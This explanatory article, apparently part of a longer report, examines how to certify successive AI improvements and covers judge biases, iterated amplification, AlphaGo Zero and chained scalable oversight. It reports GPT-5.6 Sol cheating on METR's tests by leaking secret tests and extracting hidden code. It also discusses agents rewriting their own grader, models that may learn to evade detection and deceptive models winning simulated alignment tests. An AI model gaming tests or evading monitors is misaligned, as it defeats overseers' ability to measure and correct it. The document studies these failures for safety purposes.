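The experts at OpenAI could at least sense a problem, but judges who know less than the system may not. Fresh human comparisons then certify which answers people prefer, and those preferences are evidence of quality only where people can recognise it.

Suppose people can check 80% of a system's answers, and on the other 20% they choose whichever answer is more convincing. A candidate is as good as the incumbent on the answers people can check, but on the rest it is 10 points worse and looks 10 points better. The comparison shows a gain of 2 points, when the true change is a loss of 2. As a system improves, more of its work may be beyond what people can check. The team can restrict the test to the checkable answers, but then the certificate doesn't cover the rest.

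AI judges can take over some of this work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, their own answers and answers in certain positions. Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate on questions that people get wrong.

Newer measurements show that these biases vary a lot between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that style had a much larger effect (0.10 to 0.76) than position (at most 0.04). Three judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred concise ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When one answer had been cut short, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.2 overall,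 while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini scored between 10.2 and 12.3, so using a stronger judge reduces bias but doesn't remove it.

A team can't measure such a bias from the judge's comparisons alone. If a judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time, the longer answers may be better, or the judge may be biased towards length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that telling these apart requires either an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test, or an experiment with paired versions of the answers. If two versions differ only in length, any consistent preference between them must come from the judge's bias. Across 15 judges, the bias towards length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so a team has to check its own judge.

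Telling an AI judge to ignore a misleading feature can make it miss real differences in quality. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) instructed AI judges to disregard citations and similar features of presentation. When the worse answer had citations, it won up to 50.5% of the time before the judges received the strictest instructions and never afterwards. But some instructions also made the judges declare ties between answers that differed moderately in quality. A chain that advances by small improvements would stall with such a judge.

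Human judgements on a random subset of the test can correct an AI judge. Suppose the AI judge measures a gain of 4 points on 100,000 questions. People judge 2,000 of them, and on those the AI judge overstates the gain by 2 points on average. If the differences between the AI and human scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the AI judge's measurements have a standard deviation of 20, the team can certify a gain of about 1.4 points at 95% confidence. The team has to repeat this in each round, because the next candidate may benefit from a different bias. Any errors in the human judgements also carry over into the correction.

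### Whether judging is easier than producing

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less skill than solving it. The developers of a chess program can see which version wins more games, even when the program plays far better than they do. The judges in a chain only have to decide which of two policies does better, which is less demanding than a full assessment.

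This argument is strongest where rules or tests determine success. Baldo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for language models has moved from preference reward models to rewards that a program can verify, and that these allow much longer optimisation. The argument also has some support outside such tasks. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Burns and colleagues showed in 2024 that supervision by a weak model can bring out a stronger model's capabilities. In the same year, Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Their method aimed to make the reasoning easy to follow, but clear reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion.

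Business strategy, medical advice and long research projects don't end in a clear result the way a chess game does. A judge can show that an answer is bad by finding one serious mistake, but a judge who finds none may have missed one. Chaining improvements makes judging harder because it selects answers that the judge rates highly. A judge who spots 99% of the flaws in ordinary answers may do much worse on answers that survived selection because their flaws were hard to see. Iterated amplification aims to make human judges stronger by giving them help from AI systems.

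### Cheating in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when a program checks the answers, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, faced this problem when measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

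METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

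| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards a skill the test wasn't meant to measure, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

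If the incumbent had a time horizon of 30 hours, a chain would reject Sol under the first rule and might adopt it under the third. A larger set of similar tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rule is right. All three rules also depend on detecting the cheating. A chain that rejects every candidate caught cheating will favour both honest policies and policies that cheat undetected. METR could likewise become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

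The terms of an evaluation can also let a developer withhold unfavourable results, in which case the published certificates no longer have the error rate they state. OpenAI, for example, had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

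### Keeping the evaluator out of the system's reach

Adopting a change to the evaluator can invalidate every later test, whereas an ordinary wrong adoption lowers the score but leaves the next test valid. Suppose an agent that scores 70 can edit the program that grades it, and one of its proposed changes makes that program give every policy 100. The changed agent passes and is adopted. Every later policy also scores 100, so the tests can't detect any decline.

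This is why Wu and colleagues let the system improve itself but bar candidates from altering the evaluator. Any change to the evaluator needs its own justification, and a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't authorise the change.

Protecting the evaluator's files isn't enough if the system can influence the evaluator in other ways. Sol got information about hidden tests through its submissions. The policy also partly influences a reward model that retrains on its answers, as experiments by Hahm and colleagues show. For its final test, a team can use a judge that didn't learn from the chain's outputs, which removes one source of error but not all. Hahm and colleagues also used four independent reward models to choose the best of several answers. None of the models gave higher scores for the word "AI" itself, but the word still became more common because the better answers contained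 it.

Sometimes the team has to replace the evaluator, for example because the system now gets nearly every test question right. The team should then rescore both π0 and the incumbent with the new evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

A candidate can also pass because the test doesn't cover the behaviour that has become dangerous. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In the paper's example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the resources that this group can use. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the account, but together they do.

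To find such cases, they ran each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and neither update reduced its usefulness. None of the updates came from an attacker.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
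| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were present. The rates depend heavily on how each benchmark combines tasks and updates, so they don't predict how often a deployed agent would fail. But the 43 unsafe pairs show that approving updates separately can't establish that the combined system is safe. OpenAI suspected a similar effect in its GPT-4o update, where several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

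A strict chain has an advantage here over testing updates separately and then merging them, because each candidate contains every update adopted before it, so its test covers the combination that users will get. But the test can reveal a dangerous interaction only if some task triggers it. If one task in 10,000 triggers it, a test with 2,000 random tasks has an 18% chance of including at least one such task. Even then, a single failure hardly changes an average score, so a team needs a separate rule for safety violations.

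The work of checking every combination grows quickly as an agent stores more items. If an agent has 10 stored items in each of three components, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from two or three of them, and one new item adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of items that might interact and check a combination when the agent is about to act on it. On the three benchmarks, this reduced the rate of unsafe combinations to at most 1.27% and required safety checks on 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions.

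## How iterated amplification resembles and differs from a certified chain

Iterated amplification is a training method meant to strengthen the human judge along with the system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a way to train models for tasks, such as setting economic policy, that no single person can do well or judge directly.

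### One round of amplification

The method starts with a person and a weak model. A round goes as follows:

1. Draw a question from a broad set.
2. The person breaks it into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and writes a final answer after reading the replies.
3. Train the model to produce that final answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. Repeat with the improved model, which now gives the person better replies.

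The second step is amplification. Researchers often call the third step distillation because it compresses the group's work into one model.

Suppose the person must decide which of two transit system designs is better. They might ask copies of the model which design serves more riders, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. To combine the answers, they must make value judgements, such as how much to spend now for savings later, and the model is meant to learn these along with the facts. Learning from real outcomes would be much slower, since each result would take about ten years to arrive.

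At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person knows unaided. Once it has learned the easy answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions. If the first useful model imitates one unaided person, and the person asks the model ten subquestions in each later round, the next three models stand in for 11, 111 and 1,111 people. Even if the division of labour is so inefficient that ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better to imitate.

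### Tests on five algorithmic tasks

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a program instead of a person to divide questions into subquestions and combine the replies, and they wrote a different program for each task. To call this program less often, they trained a second model to imitate it, and that model produced most of the training answers.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the program |
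|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where does an item end up after 32 identical shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Connected groups | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |
| Pattern sums | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern? | 10,000 |

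To find an item's position after 32 shuffles, the program queries the model for the position after 16, then for where an item in that position ends up after 16 more. The model then learns to answer the 32-shuffle question in one step.

Amplification solved all five tasks and was at most modestly slower than ordinary training on correct answers. It needed only thousands of examples of how to divide a question, compared with tens of millions of correct examples for ordinary training, but it took about twice as much computation per question.

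Small errors built up. At every level of difficulty, the model was less accurate than the assisted program it was copying. The assisted program was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because it needed several replies to all be correct. If copying added an error of 1% at each of the five levels up to 32 shuffles, and no errors cancelled out, the final answers would be wrong 27% of the time. The losses in the experiments were much smaller.

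Christiano and colleagues also set a threshold for moving on, raising the difficulty whenever the model matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The assisted program produced those answers, so the threshold measured how well the model copied them, not whether they were correct. The researchers could check the true accuracy because they had chosen tasks with known answers, which the intended uses would lack.

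The experiments do not show whether people can divide real problems in this way. The training questions must also include every kind of subquestion the person might ask, which is a form of the coverage requirement from the first section. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary and expected later versions to use feedback from actual people.

### Two arguments by induction

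Both schemes reason by induction. The starting policy has some desirable property, each round preserves it, and so the last policy has it too.

| | Certified chain | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What each round must preserve | The score, apart from any tolerated loss | The model's faithfulness to what the person wants |
| Source of the next policy | Any search | Imitation of the person assisted by copies |
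| Judge | An evaluator outside the system's control | The person, with help from the current model |
| Outside score | Required | None |
| Error per round | A test limits the chance of a wrong adoption to δ | Unmeasured |
| Main gap in the argument | The evaluator may be wrong | Imitation or division of labour may lose the property |

The inductive step in iterated amplification is the claim that a person with trustworthy assistants should remain trustworthy, and that a model that imitates the group closely enough should be trustworthy too. If this is true, the judge improves with every round. A certified chain has no mechanism for improving its evaluator, which can be no better after fifty adoptions than it was at the start.

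A statistical test could certify part of an amplification round. Suppose the new model gives the same answer as the assisted person on 99% of 2,000 new questions. With δ at 5%, Hoeffding's inequality then certifies that they agree on at least 96.3% of questions of that kind. This bounds the average copying error. But the test can't show that the assisted person's answers were right, and on the hardest questions there is nothing better to compare them with.

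### When ten decisions each have a small chance of error

Suppose each copy makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the final answer. A group that relies on ten copies then fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If the next model imitates this group, mistakes included, it starts its round with an error rate of 9.6%. A group of ten copies of that model fails 63% of the time, and one more round makes failure almost certain. A much lower initial error rate only delays this. If it is one in a million, the group's failure rate reaches 63% after six rounds.

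Asking three copies each time and following the majority helps a great deal if their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two copies are, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Ten such votes fail about 0.3% of the time, which is less than the original 1%, so the error shrinks from round to round. It keeps shrinking as long as it starts below about 3.5%.

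The vote does not correct errors that the copies share. The last column below assumes that in every round, a tenth of each copy's errors are common to all three.

| Rounds completed | No vote | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 0.0002% | 2.2% |

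So even a small shared part can turn a falling error rate into a rising one. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, suggests running three instances of the same language model on a patient's symptoms and comparing their outputs. The instances share weights and training data, so all three would err where the model has a gap in what it learned. Voting also makes the result worse on questions that each copy usually gets wrong. If each copy errs 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three errs about 65% of the time.

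The team sets a certified chain's failure probabilities in advance, whereas the error in amplification depends on the model, and the team may have no way to measure it.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed addressing this problem with reliability amplification, which combines mostly reliable copies of an agent into a more reliable group. In *Universality and security amplification*, he gives the example of turning an agent that stops cooperating one day in a million into a group that does so one day in a billion. He thinks this is probably possible because a group of mostly cooperative copies will rarely contain more than one uncooperative copy, though some situations could break this assumption.

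The procedure differs from a simple vote because open-ended questions can have many good answers. Three sound copies might propose three different plans, leaving no majority to follow. Christiano therefore has the copies talk before each proposes an action. They then vote for the proposals they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approval.

If each copy makes a bad proposal 1% of the time, exactly one of three copies will do so about 2.9% of the time. If the sound copies can't recognise the bad proposal, the group adopts it in a third of those cases, and its error rate stays at about 1%. If they recognise it nine times out of ten and otherwise choose at random, the group's error rate falls to about 0.13%. The improvement comes from the copies' ability to judge each other's proposals.

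When a plan has several steps, the copies have to agree on a shared plan that any of them could carry out, not only vote on each action. Otherwise, if the group adopts the first step of one copy's plan, the others may not know how to continue, and the group then depends on that copy alone. The copies also need similar abilities, since a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others can propose harmful plans whose faults they don't see.

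Reliability amplification makes the group more dependable but less capable, because discussion takes time away from the task. Ordinary amplification does the reverse. Christiano hopes that alternating the two can raise both reliability and capability, which he considers plausible but uncertain.

### The objection that errors compound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that amplification preserves good intentions even when every copy has them. If many kind people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their kindness doesn't affect what the computation does. Similarly, a large group of simple copies could solve a problem that no single copy understands, and no copy could then tell whether the solution was harmful.

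He also questions what happens without an outside score. Suppose a Go program finds slightly better moves when it runs for longer. A developer trains a second program to reproduce the result of a long run, lets that program run further, and repeats. Without game results, the developer can't tell from this process whether later versions play better or worse. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting people think for as long as they like, but he expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had little time.

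They disagree most sharply about imperfect imitation. Yudkowsky thinks a model that copies a good person exactly but is a little less clever would be fairly safe, whereas one that merely passes for that person could have any flaw people can't detect. He also thinks imitations of imitations could lose still more of the original's good qualities.

Christiano replies that harmful aims come from particular pressures in training, not merely because parts are imperfect or numerous. He plans to start with weak models free of such aims and combine them without adding those pressures, so that copying errors make the models less able but not hostile. He agrees that perfect imitation is unrealistic, so the plan also needs an overseer that can follow the reasoning of the model it supervises, and a way to find the situations in which a model would behave worst. He calls both hard problems, and says that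 proof that either is impossible would largely convince him that the approach fails.

Defenders add that each new model is only slightly more capable than its trusted overseer. Critics answer that even the first round may need a powerful learning system, which could develop aims of its own before any trusted model exists to supervise it.

The shuffle and path tasks can't settle this argument because they test whether accuracy survives repeated copying, and a task with one correct answer gives little chance to see whether a model's goals have changed. Christiano wanted to resolve the part of the argument about dividing up difficult thinking by experiment, on concrete tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

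### AlphaGo Zero's acceptance test

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, lies between the two schemes. It uses a form of expert iteration in which a search algorithm replaces the assisted person. According to Christiano and colleagues, the key difference from their method is that the search optimizes an outside objective, winning the game.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. From each position, a search runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network and usually finds a stronger move than the network's first choice. Training then teaches the network to choose the search's moves directly and to predict the winners of the finished games. The next search uses this improved network. The final version had a rating of 5,185 Elo with search,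 compared with 3,055 for the network alone.

AlphaGo Zero also had an acceptance test. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55%, it replaced the old network, generated the next training games and became the opponent for later tests. Passing therefore took at least 221 wins. If the games were independent, the binomial distribution gives these chances of passing:

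| New network's true chance of winning a game | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|
| 45% | about 1 in 40,000 |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

In the terms used for certified chains, each test had a failure probability of about 2%, with no error budget for the whole run. The first run had 700,000 training steps and about 700 tests. If every new network had been exactly as good as the old one, about 14 would still have passed. Adopting an equally good network does little harm, though, and the chance of adopting any network that would lose 55% of its games was below 2% over the whole run. The tests took about 280,000 games, and training took 4.9 million.

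After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also included results against earlier programs and human players when they calculated ratings, because ratings based only on games between versions of the same program are unrealistically high.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, which dropped the test. AlphaZero updates one network continually and always uses the latest version to generate games. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. The match against AlphaGo Zero doesn't isolate the effect of removing the test, since AlphaZero also trained on twice as many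 positions per step and no longer used the symmetries of the Go board. But AlphaZero's results do show that a long series of updates can produce large gains without certificates.

The rules of the game make this possible because they determine the exact result of every game with very little computation, and the search uses them to work out where each move leads. If an update makes the network worse, it can recover by training on the correct results of the next games. A system that answers questions about transit policy has no such results to correct it, and its mistakes can become the next model's training data. DeepMind (2017) expressed hope for similar techniques only on other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

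### Oversight by successive models

Later research studies chains in which each model supervises a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, links this research to amplification. According to the paper, both share an idea from Christiano and colleagues that a weaker system's feedback can improve a stronger system if the weaker one can judge it accurately.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated each step as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent, with Elo ratings for both. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every step, so its success rate is the product of the win rates at each step.

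Adding steps can raise or lower the chance that oversight succeeds, depending on the overseer's lead. Suppose an overseer has a lead of 1,000 points against an opponent of equal general ability, and the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, oversight in a single step succeeds half the time. Six equal steps succeed 95% of the time because each overseer keeps most of its lead, though going beyond six gradually lowers the overall success rate. Without a lead, splitting the gap into more steps lowers the success rate from the start. If the final system is 400 points stronger, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two equal steps succeed 6% of the time.

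Engels and colleagues fitted the ratings to four games between language models. At a gap of 400 points, even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting deliberately planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing escape in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

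The debate figure is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiments tested only single steps, and the calculation assumes the steps are independent. An error passed from one overseer to the next could therefore change the result.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, examine such errors in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI agents helps people research whether the next one is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the next generation takes over and helps assess its own successor. In each assessment, the people and agents have to estimate both whether the new agents are secretly pursuing other aims and whether people will be able to check the new agents' research well enough for the following round, so the induction has to preserve both properties.

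They argue that this can fail even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers miss, and agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same ones. This makes it easy to overrate a large body of evidence. If each of five tests misses a dangerous system 20% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if they are independent, but 20% of the time if they share the same blind spot. In many sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but here they may come to light only after a dangerous system is in use.

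*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds the same concern into an economic model, in which errors accumulate like "a photocopier of a photocopier" when AI checks AI. This conclusion follows partly from the assumption that the agent and its checker make related errors, so for any real chain it matters how closely related those errors are.

Other studies look for ways to bring outside information back into the loop. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates populations of models that survive by passing alignment tests. In most cases, deceptive models with high scores and low true value took over. Improving the evaluators and adapting the tests together prevented this without a large loss of performance, which no single remedy did.

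When models train on the output of earlier models, keeping some original data may help. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a small language model retrained repeatedly on generated text predicted text better when 10% of the original data was kept. The benefit depends on which data are kept and how closely the generated data match them. In amplification, the equivalent would be for the person, rather than a model imitating them, to provide new answers and checks in every round.

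A team could also combine the two schemes by letting the incumbent help people compare its answers with a candidate's. The incumbent might check sources or look for mistakes in both, while a held-out test limits the effect of chance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a related approach for AI agents already in use. It adds a formal guarantee to cautious oversight by a weaker evaluator. The guarantee comes from conformal methods, which use past cases to set a decision threshold that controls the error rate.

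In the combined scheme, every adoption would change the judges' assistant and therefore the evaluator, so the team would have to rescore π0 and the incumbent each time. The team would also need some questions with independently known answers to measure whether the new assistant makes the judges more accurate or only more confident.
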